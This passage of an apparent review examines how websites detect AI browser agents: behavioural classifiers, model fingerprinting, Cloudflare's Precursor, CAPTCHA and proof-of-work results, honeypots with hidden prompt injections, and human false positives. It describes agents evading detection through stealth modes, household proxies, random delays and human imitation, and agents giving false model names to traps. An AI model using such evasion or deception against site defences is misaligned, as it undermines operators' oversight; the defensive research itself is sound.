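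A classifier that used only the straightness of the pointer's path also achieved 100% recall for agents, but only because it labeled every visitor an agent. Since agents were one of three equally sized classes, its precision was only 33%. A vendor that reported only recall could advertise this detector as perfect.

Choudhary and colleagues expected agents to stand out by pausing while the model decides what to do and then acting in a burst. They designed four features to capture this rhythm, but removing all four made no difference. Their detector recognizes Playwright rather than a language model. An ordinary script that uses Playwright without any AI should leave much the same traces, but the study cannot show whether the detector would tell such a script from an agent, because the study's bots were artificial. Clicks by the "scripted" bots, for instance, lasted 50 milliseconds on average,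 while an unmodified Playwright click takes less than 2.

The human recordings are also a problem because they don't cover the same tasks as Claude's. Someone solving a CAPTCHA moves the mouse almost constantly, but someone reading Wikipedia may leave it still for minutes. To check whether such differences affected the results, the researchers removed features that obviously depended on the task, such as typing speed, and still detected every agent. However, they kept the rate of mouse events, which also depends on the task and is one of the two features their smallest detector needs. Recordings of people doing the same ten tasks as Claude would be a much better test.

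### Recognising the model behind an agent

The pauses that Choudhary and colleagues could do without do matter for identifying the model behind an agent. Many agent products let the operator choose that model, and in *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) tested whether a website can identify it. They gave 14 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and several open models, the same 1,050 tasks. Each task involved answering a question from Wikipedia or choosing a product on Amazon.

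The researchers varied the model and held almost everything else constant. All 14 models worked from screenshots through the same control software, Midscene.js, in a fresh browser with the same window size and the same instructions for each task, so they shared the traits that separate agent products. A script recorded clicks, scrolling, key presses and page changes, and the researchers reduced each visit to 41 features for an XGBoost classifier.

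The paper's headline F1 score of "up to 96%" is for the easiest model to identify, ByteDance's Seed-2.0-Lite, on one set of questions. The average F1 score across all 14 models was between 73% and 79%, depending on the set of tasks. This is still far better than guessing, which would be right about 7% of the time.

Timing helped the classifier most, especially how much the gaps between actions varied and how long the model took to begin. The gaps include the time a model needs to produce its next instruction, so they also depend on the computers it runs on. The researchers ran most of the open models on their own hardware and reached the others through outside services. The classifier still worked well when they changed the serving software for three models. They did not change the type of processor or the servers' location, so some of what the classifier learned may reflect the hosting rather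 than the model.

The classifiers performed poorly on tasks and control software they had not been trained on. A classifier trained on one set of tasks and tested on another set from the same website scored between 0.41 and 0.56. One trained on agents controlled by Midscene.js did little better than chance on agents controlled by BrowserUse. Training on both brought the score back to between 0.74 and 0.81. A website operator would therefore need examples of each model in each kind of control software they expect to encounter.

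It would also need a long visit, since the average score was 0.27 after 10 events, 0.56 after 50 and 0.72 after 100. Models missing from the training data were even harder to identify. On a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, the classifier scored above 0.6 at telling most of them from familiar models. It scored as low as 0.38 for Seed-2.0-Lite, which was the easiest model to recognize when it was in the training data.

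Lugoloobi and colleagues present this mainly as a danger to the agent's user. A hostile site that recognizes the model can choose hidden instructions known to work on it. The method is less useful for holding anyone responsible, because thousands of unrelated operators may use the same model. The researchers assume the site already knows its visitor is an agent, and they recorded no human visits.

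### Precursor

On 13 July 2026, Cloudflare began offering all its customers Precursor, which detects bots by monitoring behaviour throughout a visit (Cloudflare, *Precursor introduces session-based bot detection*, 2026). Cloudflare's earlier script ran once and looked for signs of an automated browser, whereas Precursor can also catch a visitor that looks normal on arrival but later behaves like software. Cloudflare's free tools had blocked only one of the seven agents that Wang and colleagues tested, which gave the company a reason to add Precursor.

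*Introducing Precursor*, by Elmore and Wolters, explains that Cloudflare adds the Precursor script to a site's pages in a disguised form that it assembles afresh for each response. The script monitors pointer movement, keyboard activity, changes of focus (which part of the page is ready for input) and whether the page is visible, and sends the records to Cloudflare at regular intervals. Elmore and Wolters state that it records the timing of key presses but not which keys the visitor presses. SiliconANGLE's *Cloudflare launches Precursor to catch bots by watching entire sessions* (2026) also lists scrolling and clipboard activity among the signals.

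Programs on Cloudflare's servers then check the records against one another. For example, key presses should occur only when a text field has the focus, and pointer movement should be consistent with when the page was visible. The programs also check how the pointer moves. A person's pointer tends to follow an arc because the wrist pivots, and it trembles slightly, while simple automation moves it in straight lines or perfect curves. The results accumulate over the visit, so a bot cannot erase them by reloading the page.

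Site owners choose how these signals are used, according to Cloudflare's *Precursor* documentation. "Monitor" mode only collects them. In "Armed" mode, they can change a visitor's bot score and withdraw the clearance earned by passing an earlier challenge, so the visitor may have to pass another one during the same visit. Cloudflare warns that sites that did not use its earlier script may see more traffic score below 30, the range it treats as automated, but it does not estimate how many of those extra visitors would be people.

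Some weeks after the launch, Lee and Elmore reported in *Unveiling good and bad behaviors on the Agentic Internet* that Precursor made 206 million evaluations in 24 hours across 73,438 zones (Cloudflare's term for the domains its customers manage). These figures show that the system runs at scale, but not how well it works. Lee and Elmore do not say how many of those zones used Armed mode, and none of Cloudflare's descriptions of Precursor gives its recall, its false positive rate or a list of the agents it can detect. Elmore and Wolters use a mouse automation library as their example of a bot and show no results for an AI agent.

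The published experiments make it plausible that Precursor catches many current agents, because a pointer that appears at a button without travelling there is easier to spot than one that follows a slightly too smooth path. Only Cloudflare has the data to show how often Precursor mistakes people for agents.

### Visits shared by a person and an agent

All the experiments above assume that each visit comes from one kind of visitor. On Precursor's first sites, Lee and Elmore found that behaviour often changed from human to agent and back within a visit. Their example is a customer who browses a shop and then hands the checkout to an automated assistant. They give no figure for how often this happens, but products such as Comet are designed to allow such handovers.

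Features that summarise a whole visit work badly in such cases. Suppose the buyer of the running shoes types 60 characters into the search box and product filters, and BrowserUse then types 60 more at the checkout. With the averages Wang and colleagues measured, the mean pause between keys for the whole visit would be about 63 milliseconds, half the human figure and twelve times the agent's. A classifier trained on unmixed visits has no examples of mixed ones and might choose either label.

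One remedy is to classify short stretches of a visit separately, but each stretch then contains less evidence. A checkout may take less than the minute that the combined classifier needed to reach its best score. Accumulating evidence over the visit, as Precursor does, helps against a bot that tries to start over. It is less suited to a visit in which the visitor really does change, because the earlier evidence describes someone else.

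People who operate a browser themselves also enter text written by a model. Xu and Malkin ran surveys with 250 paid participants in the summer of 2025 and used copying and pasting as one of their main signs that someone had taken an answer from a chatbot. They suspected under 10% of participants on the recruitment platform Prolific of this, and over 80% on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. None of the participants used a browser agent, yet many of their visits contained a paste event, the feature that Wang and colleagues' classifier relied on most.

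Even if a detector found the exact moment of a handover, the site would still have to decide how to respond. Lee and Elmore warn that site owners could block visits they want, and advise them to consider what the visitor is trying to do. If the shoe shop sets Precursor to challenge anything that starts to behave like software, it may interrupt a purchase the customer asked for. The same change could also mean malicious software has taken over the customer's browser, and the timing of the key presses would not show which had happened.

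## How detection fares against agents that do not cooperate

The classifiers in the last two sections sorted visits that researchers had already recorded. A website that wants to keep agents out has to decide while the visitor waits, and some visitors disguise themselves. Many sites rely on a challenge, a test visitors must pass to get in.

### What each kind of challenge assumes

The oldest kind of test, the CAPTCHA, sets a puzzle that should be easy for people and hard for software, such as reading distorted letters. Fayolle and colleagues note that machine learning can now solve many older designs, and that "CAPTCHA farms" pay people to solve them for bots. AI agents further weaken the assumption that these puzzles are hard for software, because a program that can read a screenshot and click on what it finds can treat the puzzle like any other web page.

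Hidden browser checks, such as Google's reCAPTCHA v3 and Cloudflare's Turnstile, run a script that looks for signs of automation in the browser, usually without showing a puzzle. reCAPTCHA also looks for them in cursor movements, cookies and browsing behaviour. These checks depend on software either using a different browser from a person or using the same one differently. A local agent in its user's own copy of Chrome can differ from the user only in how it uses the browser.

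A proof-of-work challenge makes the browser do a calculation before it gets the page. Anubis, an open-source example, uses SHA-256, a function that turns any input into a code that nobody can predict without computing it. The browser has to find a number that, combined with a text from the server, gives a code starting with enough zeros. If the code must start with *k* zero bits, the search takes

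2^*k* tries on average,

while the server can check the answer with one calculation. This does not distinguish people from machines at all. It assumes that automated visitors make so many requests that a small cost for each one becomes a burden. An agent that buys one pair of running shoes pays that cost once, and it is almost certainly trivial next to the cost of running the language model.

### Nine protected websites

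Fayolle and colleagues tested these defences in early 2026 on nine copies of a simple website. Seven copies each had a different type of defence: robots.txt, a user-agent filter, reCAPTCHA v3, Prosopo's CAPTCHA, Anubis, Turnstile, or a pair of free Cloudflare tools (Bot Fight Mode and Block AI Bots). The eighth combined the open-source defences (robots.txt, the filter, Prosopo and Anubis), and the ninth combined robots.txt and the filter with Turnstile and Cloudflare's free tools.

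To pass, most agents had to fill in a form and submit it with a code that changed on every visit. If an agent failed, the researchers ran it again with instructions to change its approach when blocked, but this did not improve the overall success rate.

| Agent | Sites passed, out of 9 | Defences that stopped it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | 9 | None |
| Claude for Chrome with Sonnet 4.5 | 9 | None |
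| Claude for Chrome with Opus 4.5 | 7 | Prosopo, open-source combination |
| BrowserUse (local) | 7 | Prosopo, open-source combination |
| ChatGPT Agent | 7 | Turnstile, Cloudflare combination |
| BrowserUse (cloud) | 6 or 7, depending on the model | Prosopo, open-source combination, sometimes Cloudflare combination |
| Skyvern | 6 | reCAPTCHA, Prosopo (timed out), open-source combination |
| Crawl4AI | 5 | Prosopo, Cloudflare's free tools, both combinations |

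Robots.txt, the user-agent filter and Anubis stopped none of the agents, although Anubis stopped all three simple scrapers in the test. Prosopo's CAPTCHA was the most effective single defence, but the puzzle's difficulty did not explain every failure. Claude for Chrome with Opus 4.5 found the right place to click and then failed to click it. The researchers blame a less capable model, but Anthropic marketed Opus 4.5 as the more capable of the two models, and OpenClaw passed with it. The fault more likely lay in the software that carries out the clicks, which a vendor could fix in an update.

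Turnstile let in OpenClaw but kept out ChatGPT Agent, which waited indefinitely for the check to finish, probably because of unusual request headers. ChatGPT Agent was the only agent in the test that identified itself with a signature, so it was the easiest to hold to account.

The result for Cloudflare's free tools is hard to generalise. They let cURL through, even though its user-agent string identifies it. The researchers concluded that Bot Fight Mode blocks only traffic from known data centres, and they tested from university addresses with a good reputation. The tools might have stopped more visitors if the tests had been run from a rented server.

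### Stealth modes

Two of the products also offer stealth modes, which their makers advertise as harder to detect. BrowserUse's stealth mode passed four of the nine sites, compared with six or seven for its ordinary cloud mode. Crawl4AI's also passed four, compared with five for its ordinary mode, and it failed reCAPTCHA and Turnstile, which the ordinary mode passed.

Crawl4AI's stealth mode was probably detected because of the contradictions it introduces, and BrowserUse's because it connected from data-centre IP addresses that Google and Cloudflare had blacklisted. BrowserUse's ordinary cloud mode used a nearly identical browser but connected from household addresses, and it passed reCAPTCHA and Cloudflare's free tools, which the stealth mode failed. This suggests that these defences depend heavily on the address a visitor connects from.

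Disguise did not always backfire. Crawl4AI's "undetected browser" mode passed six sites, one more than its ordinary mode. The poor results therefore show that some vendors built their disguises badly, not that a good disguise is impossible. Claude for Chrome needed little disguise because it ran in an ordinary browser on an ordinary connection.

### Recognisable in the data, admitted in practice

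The same study found that a classifier could separate all the agents almost perfectly, yet two of the agents got past every defence. Both can be true because the classifier only had to separate kinds of visitor it had been trained on. A deployed defence has to handle millions of unfamiliar computers, and it often has to classify a visitor before the visitor has done anything.

Vendors also choose to let doubtful visitors in. Pope argues in *Introducing Adaptive Intelligence*, a Cloudflare post from August 2026, that customers can live with an occasional bot but wrongly turning away a real visitor "is the failure that actually costs". A recognisable fingerprint also keeps nobody out until someone writes a rule that uses it, and some site owners would not want such a rule because the agent may be bringing them a customer.

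Wang and colleagues found a similar gap when they ran their seven agents through the same three tasks with two of Cloudflare's free controls, AI Crawl Control and Block AI Bots, switched on. Cloudflare fully blocked only Manus, which is in its directory of verified bots and so had probably identified itself. The other six agents finished their tasks. Cloudflare blocked some requests from ClaudeBot, Perplexity-User and ChatGPT-User, but the ClaudeBot and Perplexity-User requests came from the vendors' servers, while the local agents, Claude for Chrome and Comet, kept working in the user's browser.

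Wang and colleagues compare this result with that of their own classifier, which detected all seven agents. The comparison is unfair to Cloudflare. Their classifier had trained on hundreds of visits by the same agents to the same website, and it never had to block anyone. The Cloudflare controls they tested mainly target crawlers and assistants that fetch pages, and are not the company's paid bot management. Cloudflare has since released Precursor, its behavioural detector.

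Fayolle and colleagues write that the paid versions of Bot Fight Mode add controls but use the same detection technology. Cloudflare has published no test of Precursor or its paid products against named agents. The two studies are therefore good evidence about the free protection a small website got in early 2026, but weak evidence about what a bank can buy now.

### Household addresses

An agent that uses a residential proxy appears to connect from a household's address, so the site no longer sees a data-centre address that would suggest automated traffic. If the site blocks the household's address, it may also block the people who live there.

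Proxies also defeat limits on how many requests one address can make. Pope describes attackers who spread their requests across a large proxy network, keep the rate from each address low and change the browser fingerprint, so that each request appears to come from a new visitor. To catch such an attack, an intermediary has to find what the requests have in common. A CDN with traffic from millions of sites can do this far better than a single online shop.

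How much agent traffic goes through residential proxies is unknown. Fayolle and colleagues tested three cloud products and found that two used residential proxies in their ordinary modes. The practice is therefore not limited to criminals, but three products are too few to estimate its share of agent traffic.

Local agents cause the same difficulty without a proxy. They use the customer's own IP address, so no one can tell from the address whether the customer or an agent is clicking.

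### Traps for language models

A defender can set a trap that only a language model would fall into, instead of looking for traces of software. For *LLM Agent Honeypot*, Reworr and Volkov (2024) of Palisade Research set up a honeypot, a deliberately vulnerable server that exists only to attract attackers. They hid prompt injections in it, which are pieces of text meant to give a language model new instructions. In this case, the instructions were to return a certain command or answer a simple question.

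Ordinary attack software cannot follow such instructions, but a person can, so Reworr and Volkov also measured how fast each attacker replied. A person needs time to read the instructions, whereas the researchers' own test agents, built on GPT-4o, typically replied in under 1.7 seconds. They classified an attacker that obeyed the injection as a potential AI agent, and one that also replied quickly as a confirmed one.

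The honeypot recorded 8,130,731 attempts and eight potential agents in about three months, about one in a million. Even those eight are uncertain. In one session the attacker often paused for more than ten seconds, and the researchers suspect a person was following the instructions. The count also leaves out any agent that ignored the injection. The time limit is probably less reliable now, since a newer model that reasons at length before each step could look like a person.

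Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky (2025), in *Cloak, Honey, Trap*, widened the range of traps to 15 techniques, most of which do not use prompt injection. Some hide valuable files behind misleading information, some plant bait that exposes an AI attacker, and others keep the attacker in a loop. In tests, the techniques protected all 11 practice machines. However, *Optional Traps* (2026) points out that few studies of this kind include a control, an equally well-secured system without the traps, so it is often unclear how much of the protection comes from the traps.

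Later results are mixed. *Hacking the Hackers* (2026), a white paper from the security company Horizon3.ai, concludes that deception still works on AI attackers, though for different reasons than on people. It draws on 10,962 decisions by 21 models and a comparison with 47 human security testers. Crude prompt injection has worked less well. In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) placed an injection in a honeypot that asked attacking agents to name their model. None of the 30 runs produced a true name, and every agent recognised the text as a prompt injection. In 12 of the 21 runs where the laboratory setup had not revealed the trap, the agent went on to call the server a honeypot or trap.

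The agents still sent something to the address in the injection on 27 occasions, usually an empty message or a false name. A defender who only wanted to know whether a language model was present could have learned it from those replies, but would have alerted the attacker.

Pasquini and colleagues had much more success when they made the question part of the service. One of their traps offers login keys but requires the visitor to state which model it is running, as if the protocol required it, and then to write short work records. Agents gave the true name in 14 of 15 runs, and none treated the request as hostile during the attack. In a larger test with 15 models, the stated name and writing style together identified the right model in 90 to 92% of runs.

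In a test with six models, telling agents to give a false name cut the accuracy of their stated names from 95% to 8%. Writing style still identified the model in 77% of runs, compared with 81% without the instruction. The 77% probably overstates the method's accuracy, because the classifier was trained on the same models doing the same task. Across all 15 models, writing style alone identified the model correctly only about half the time.

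Attackers can also learn to avoid traps. Pasquini and colleagues cite Rouxii, an AI security tester that correctly identified open-source honeypots 97% of the time when its instructions included clues to look for, and 19% of the time without those clues.

These methods suit a honeypot better than an online shop. A honeypot has no legitimate visitors, so its owner can mislead everyone who arrives. A shop that planted false information would mislead its customers' agents as well as attackers. Ayzenshteyn and colleagues also show that a trap can get an agent to run untrusted code, which might give the defender access to the attacker's computer. A CDN could hardly do that to a customer who uses a shopping agent. The milder approach, a form that asks for a few sentences of text, could work on an ordinary site, but it would identify the model, not the person using it.

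### Updates, unknown agents and imitation

A defence that works today will need maintenance. Fayolle and colleagues noticed changes in several of their tools within four months, and Kang and colleagues expect their classifier to get worse as agents change. Kang and colleagues did not test the classifier on agents it had not been trained on, or on an agent trying to imitate a person.

Lugoloobi and colleagues came closest to such a test when they disguised the behaviour of their 14 models in two ways. Random delays between actions sharply reduced a classifier's ability to recognise the models. Standardised browsing instructions cut its F1 score on one set of shopping tasks from 0.917 to 0.443. Retraining the classifier on disguised visits largely reversed the effect of the delays and raised the score under standardised instructions to 0.955, above the original 0.917.

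This is encouraging for detectors, with two reservations. The classifier was telling models apart, and hiding which model is in use is a different problem from passing as human. It was also retrained on labelled examples of the disguise, which an intermediary can collect from a product anyone can buy but cannot easily get from an operator who has modified an agent in private.

Kang and colleagues argue that imitating people takes a lot of effort. They rank the TLS layer as the hardest to imitate and expect fine details of human behaviour to be difficult too. A local agent that uses a real copy of Chrome does not need to imitate the TLS layer, because its handshake is already genuine. Zhu, Zheng and Yu (2026), in *Turing Test on Screen*, cast doubt on the difficulty of imitating behaviour. They found that unmodified agents on mobile phones are easy to detect from their touch movements, but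 that agents can imitate people closely without doing their tasks any worse. Their results are for phone apps, and a mouse and keyboard leave different traces, but they make it risky to assume that agents' pointer movements will stay clumsy.

On 31 August 2026, Pope announced Adaptive Intelligence, a detection engine for Cloudflare's enterprise customers that is meant to address these problems. Earlier versions of Cloudflare's machine-learning model stayed fixed until the next release, but the new engine retrains continuously on live traffic. It also combines network signals with data from Turnstile and Precursor. Cloudflare first has each new version score traffic without affecting anyone, and does not release it if it would treat real people worse.

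The engine can also detect a bot without visibly reacting, so that the bot's operator does not learn which trait gave it away. Of two parts still to come, one will create narrow rules and withdraw them at random intervals, and the other will learn from mistakes that customers report.

Pope gives no accuracy figures. The engine learns partly from the outcomes of challenges, so if an agent passes every challenge, as OpenClaw did in the tests, its visits may look human in the training data. Silent detection makes outside testing harder, because a researcher whose agent gets through cannot tell whether Cloudflare missed it or chose not to react.

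### Whether detectors or agents have the advantage

Detectors have done well in laboratories partly because most agents were not trying to hide. The agents typed impossibly fast and moved the pointer in jumps because their makers had no need to prevent it. If blocking becomes common, vendors will have a reason to change this behavior, and most of the changes look easy compared with building the agent.

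Pope concedes that a determined attacker will always get through, and presents Adaptive Intelligence as a way to make attacks too slow and expensive to be worth running. That aim is realistic against an operator who tests thousands of stolen passwords or copies a whole catalogue, because the operator has to repeat the same actions many times. Each repetition gives the CDN more evidence to connect, and the operator pays for every model call and proxy connection.

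Detection is harder when one person runs one local agent. The agent makes a single visit from a real home IP address in a real browser, so an intermediary has little repetition to detect and can do little to make the visit more expensive. It may still identify the agent by how it types and clicks, but only while agents do so differently from people.

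## People mistaken for agents

An intermediary can catch more local agents by acting on weaker evidence, but it will also flag more people. Even a small error rate matters, because most sites have far more human visitors than agents.

### Why precision depends on the number of agents

Let *r* be a detector's recall, *f* its false positive rate, and *a* the share of visits that come from agents. The detector correctly flags *ra* of all visits and wrongly flags *f*(1 − *a*), so

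precision = *ra* ÷ (*ra* + *f*(1 − *a*)).

Suppose a shop receives a million sessions. Agents that send no signature account for 2% of them, and people for the rest. A detector with 99% recall flags 19,800 of the 20,000 agents. The number of people it flags depends on the false positive rate:

| False positive rate | People flagged, out of 980,000 | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 980 | 95% |
| 2.75% | 26,950 | 42% |

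At the higher rate, most of the flagged visitors are people, even though the detector correctly classifies 97% of people and 99% of agents.

If agents made up only 0.1% of sessions, even a false positive rate of 0.1% would mean that about half the sessions flagged as agents came from people. That share is plausible, since recognisable agents probably sent fewer than one in 1,000 requests for HTML pages at the end of 2025.

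A detector that checks visitors repeatedly, as Cloudflare's Precursor does throughout a session, has more chances to be wrong. If each check has an independent 0.1% chance of mistaking a person for an agent, someone who goes through 20 checks has about a 2% chance of being flagged at least once. Real mistakes are probably not independent, because an unusual browser will still be unusual at the next check. The detector would then flag fewer people, but it would flag the same people repeatedly.

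### What a perfect score can establish

The 2.75% comes from the best published result for telling agents from people. Wang and colleagues' combined classifier made no mistakes on its test data, which was a fifth of the total and so included about 109 of the 546 human sessions.

A detector with a false positive rate of *f* has a (1 − *f*)^109 chance of getting through 109 independent human sessions without a mistake. Setting that chance at 5% gives the upper limit of a 95% confidence bound:

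(1 − *f*)^109 = 0.05, so *f* ≈ 3 ÷ 109 ≈ 2.75%.

The perfect score is therefore compatible with both rows of the table above.

Even this limit is optimistic, because it treats the sessions as independent visits by a random sample of people. The sessions came from 56 undergraduates at one university, nearly ten from each. A student who types like an agent would probably do so in every session, so the number of students matters more than the number of sessions. If the researchers had tested all 56 students without a mistake, the upper limit on the share of people misjudged would still be about 5%.

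The same student's sessions may also have been in both the training and test data, as Wang and colleagues do not mention keeping each student's sessions together when they split the data. If they were, a classifier could do well by recognising individual students instead of learning how people in general differ from agents.

In *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning*, Saeb, Lonini and colleagues (2017) used smartphone sensor data from 30 people to classify activities such as walking and climbing stairs. The error rate was about 2% when they split the records at random, but 7 to 9% when they tested the classifier only on people it had not seen in training. The size of this difference will vary for web visits, but the students' computers would have made them easy to recognise. The 56 students produced 57 different browser fingerprints, none of which matched an agent's.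 Wang and colleagues warn that a person's fingerprint could still match an agent's outside their experiment.

The study's privacy protections may have given the classifier another shortcut. People used a separate version of the website, which disabled scripts that collected identifying data. If this left some values blank only for people, the classifier could have used the blanks to tell them from agents.

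Even when no person's records appear in both the training and test sets, a classifier's accuracy can still be overestimated. *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies*, a commentary on the work of Saeb and colleagues, points out that developers in a small study have seen everyone's data and may tune the classifier to fit it. The commentary recommends large test sets kept separate from the start, or a replication with a plan registered in advance.

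Kang and colleagues tested each of their 30 participants on a classifier trained on the other 29, so no one appeared in both the training and test data. The classifier made no mistakes, but with only 30 people, the upper limit on its error rate for humans is still about 10%. When it used only the timing of requests, its F1 score for humans was 0.54, the lowest of any class. Fayolle and colleagues had only about eight human visits in each test, so the same calculation gives an upper limit of about 31%.

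### Privacy tools and uncommon browsers

*FP-Inconsistent* (2024) measured a false positive rate of 3.2% for a set of rules that flag contradictions in a browser's fingerprint. The researchers had bought traffic from 20 bot services and searched it for impossible combinations, such as iPhones with screen sizes that Apple has never sold. Adding the rules to the commercial detector DataDome raised the share of bot requests it caught from 55% to 77%.

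They then sent students a private link to the same site, and the rules flagged about 70 of the students' 2,206 requests. The researchers suggest that some students were experimenting with tools that change the user-agent string. That may be right, but the rules still mistook people for agents. The researchers call the error rate low, but in the shop example it would reduce precision to about 39%, even with 99% recall.

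They also tested privacy tools. The rules flagged every request from Tor Browser, which sends traffic through relays in other places, because the relay's location did not match the browser's time zone. DataDome also flagged every Tor request. BotD, another detector, flagged none, but it had missed more of the purchased bots than DataDome.

DataDome's false positive rate was 41% for Brave, a browser that alters some of its fingerprint to prevent tracking. DataDome flagged every Brave request after roughly the first ten from each device, so a longer test would have given a higher rate. But repeatedly requesting an experimental page is not normal browsing and may have looked automated. DataDome may also have changed since 2024.

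Small groups can greatly affect the overall error rate. The researchers put Brave's market share at about 1%. If a detector wrongly flagged 41% of that group, it would add 0.41 percentage points to the overall false positive rate, four times the total in the first row of the shop example. The rules did not flag any requests from Safari or from Chrome with two popular ad blockers, so the average error rate across all visitors can be low while Tor users are always flagged.

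Blocking also depends on which intermediary a site uses. *Detecting Bot Detection* (2026) found that providers with bot detection on by default blocked automated browsers on 26 to 37% of sites, compared with 0 to 16% for other providers. Even Firefox-based crawlers were blocked on 7% of sites, mostly by Cloudflare. The study had no true human baseline, so these figures are not error rates for people. Still, a person whose browser resembles one of those crawlers would probably have more trouble on some CDNs than on others.

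### People who share an address

Internet providers that are short of addresses use carrier-grade network address translation (CGNAT), which has many customers share one address. Customers do not choose this and usually do not know about it. CGNAT is most common where internet use grew after North American and European organisations had received most of the older, IPv4 addresses.

In *One IP address, many users*, Giotsas and Fayed studied the consequences of address sharing on Cloudflare's network. They trained a classifier to recognise CGNAT addresses from traits such as the variety of software and destinations behind each one. Cloudflare's customers rate-limited these addresses three times as often as others, even though the traffic from CGNAT addresses was more likely to be human, according to Cloudflare's bot scores. A limit that is reasonable for one household can easily be too low for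 hundreds of people sharing an address.

The burden is greater in some regions than in others. Much of Africa and of Central and Southeast Asia relies on CGNAT, and African addresses had the highest number of distinct user-agent strings per address, which suggests that more people share each one. Rate limiting a single address in these regions can slow or stop many customers at once.

Giotsas and Fayed conclude that Cloudflare's own bot detection does not share this bias. The median share of requests it labelled as bots was 4.8% for CGNAT addresses and 4.7% for others, and the mean shares were 7% and 13.1%. These figures are reassuring but do not establish equal error rates, because the labels come from the detector being examined. If CGNAT addresses carry fewer bots, similar medians could hide more people wrongly labelled as bots. Testing the detector on visitors known to be human would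 settle the question.

The problem also occurs in rich countries. In a mailing-list discussion about blacklisted CGNAT addresses, Miller (2025), a network operator, reported having to replace the addresses of about 10,000 customers in California, Texas and Florida within 72 hours. Miller had found the addresses listed as proxies or VPNs, but not as sources of abuse. This is only one operator's account, but it illustrates how a wrong entry in an address database can affect thousands of people who have done nothing unusual.

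### Assistive tools and workplace networks

No one appears to have published a false positive rate for people who use screen readers, other assistive tools, VPNs or corporate proxies. Friendly Captcha's *Cloudflare Turnstile Accessibility* claims that Turnstile often blocks VPN and corporate-proxy users and traps people with disabilities in endless checks. Friendly Captcha sells a competing product and gives no measurements to support the claim.

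Behavioural detectors could plausibly mistake people who use assistive tools for agents. The two most important features in Wang and colleagues' combined classifier were whether a visitor had pasted text and how much the curvature of the pointer's path varied. Someone who navigates by keyboard may never move the pointer, and dictation software can insert a whole sentence at once. A password manager can fill in a form as abruptly as Claude for Chrome does. None of the laboratory studies reports results for such visitors, so the near-perfect scores don't show whether detectors would classify them correctly.

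### What vendors publish about their errors

DataDome advertises a false positive rate below 0.01%, one of the few figures that any vendor publishes. Its *9 Questions to Ask Your Bot Management Provider About False Positive Rates* explains this as humans seeing fewer than one in 10,000 of DataDome's CAPTCHAs. The rate is therefore the share of challenges that go to people, or one minus precision, and doesn't show how likely a person is to be challenged.

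DataDome states in a press release that it challenges fewer than 1 in 10,000 human requests, and that this ensures 99.99% of challenges go to bots. The second claim does not follow from the first, because the share of people who are challenged is different from the share of challenges that go to people. In the shop example, challenging 1 in 10,000 of the 980,000 people would mean 98 mistaken challenges, or about 0.5% of all challenges. To keep that share below 0.01%, the detector could challenge no more than about two people.

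DataDome's measure also improves when bots attack a site. If 90% of the million sessions came from bots and the detector caught 99% of them, it could challenge 89 of the 100,000 people and still meet the 0.01% target. The error rate for people would be about 440 times as high as in the shop example, even though the advertised figure would be the same.

DataDome says it knows its false positive rate because it keeps monitoring visitors after they pass a CAPTCHA. This can catch bots that pay people to solve the CAPTCHA, but it cannot count the people who give up and leave. The reported rate is also hard to reconcile with the Brave results, unless DataDome has since corrected the problem or the test was unrepresentative. DataDome acknowledges that the industry has no standard definition of a false positive, and that products which block visitors outright cannot detect their own mistakes.

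Cloudflare gives customers a "challenge solve rate" for each of their rules, calculated as challenges solved divided by challenges issued. According to its documentation, this indicates the rule's false positive percentage. Like DataDome's figure, it covers only visitors who received a challenge, not all human visitors. It also counts every visitor who solves the challenge as human, although OpenClaw and Claude for Chrome can pass Turnstile, and it counts people who fail or leave as bots. The rate can therefore overstate or understate the rule's false positives.

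Cloudflare reports that Turnstile blocked over a million automated sign-ups in a month "without a reported false positive". But a person wrongly blocked from signing up may leave without reporting it. Neither company appears to publish error rates for visitors known to be human, broken down by browser, country or assistive tool.

Browser makers could measure some of this independently. Mozilla's *Firefox’s CAPTCHA Detection* describes code that counts how often a CAPTCHA lets a user through automatically and how often it shows a puzzle. Comparing these counts across countries and privacy settings would indicate who gets challenged most, although some copies of Firefox are controlled by software, not people. Mozilla does not appear to have published any results.

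### How many mistakes each response can tolerate

Whether an error rate is acceptable depends on what happens to the people flagged. Let *B* be the benefit of acting against an agent and *C* the harm of doing the same to a person. Acting on every flag does more good than harm only if *raB* is greater than *f*(1 − *a*)*C*, which means

*f* < *ra* ÷ (1 − *a*) × *B* ÷ *C*.

The table applies this to the shop, where agents make up 2% of sessions and recall is 99%. The harm values are illustrative. The last column gives the number of independent human sessions a detector would have to classify correctly, with no mistakes, to show with 95% confidence that its error rate is low enough.

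| Response | Harm to a person, relative to the benefit | Precision needed | Highest tolerable false positive rate | Error-free human sessions needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow the visitor down | ¼ | 20% | 8% | About 40 |
| Show a challenge | 1 | 50% | 2% | About 150 |
| Block the visitor | 19 | 95% | 0.1% | About 2,800 |
| Accuse the visitor | 999 | 99.9% | 0.002% | About 150,000 |

On these assumptions, the 109 test sessions would be enough to justify slowing visitors down but not quite enough to justify challenging them, even if the sessions had been a random sample.

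A delay of a second or two does little harm to one person but adds up for an agent that makes thousands of requests. However, a person delayed by mistake gets no explanation and may think the site is slow, so the site's operator is unlikely to learn of the mistake. A strict rate limit on a shared address can also effectively block the people who use it.

*FP-Inconsistent* recommends showing a CAPTCHA to visitors who may be bots instead of blocking them, and storing the result in a cookie so that they need not repeat it. This works well for people who can solve the puzzle and keep cookies, but much less well for a blind visitor whose screen reader cannot handle the puzzle or someone whose browser deletes cookies after each visit. Anonymous credentials, which let a browser prove that it has passed a check without identifying its user, could save some people from repeating the CAPTCHA.

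The harm of a mistaken block depends on the site. A shopper can buy shoes elsewhere, but someone blocked from the website of a benefits office or a bank may have no alternative. A site can limit the damage by offering another way in, such as a telephone number, which would also help it discover its mistakes.

Accusing someone of using an agent requires much better evidence than blocking a session, because the effects of an accusation can last. A marketplace might close a seller's account, or a survey company might refuse to pay a participant, because it believes an agent did the work. With a false positive rate of 0.1%, which might be tolerable for blocking, the shop would wrongly accuse people in 980 of every million sessions. Someone who visited 100 times would have about a 10% chance of at least one false flag if the errors were independent.

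Requiring several flags before accusing someone helps only if the errors are random. A detector that flags every Tor user will flag an innocent one on every visit, so its flags don't show whether that visitor is an agent. A second detector does not help if it also relies on the mismatch between IP address and time zone. The accuser needs evidence with a different source of error, and an error rate measured on people whose browsers and connections resemble those of the accused.

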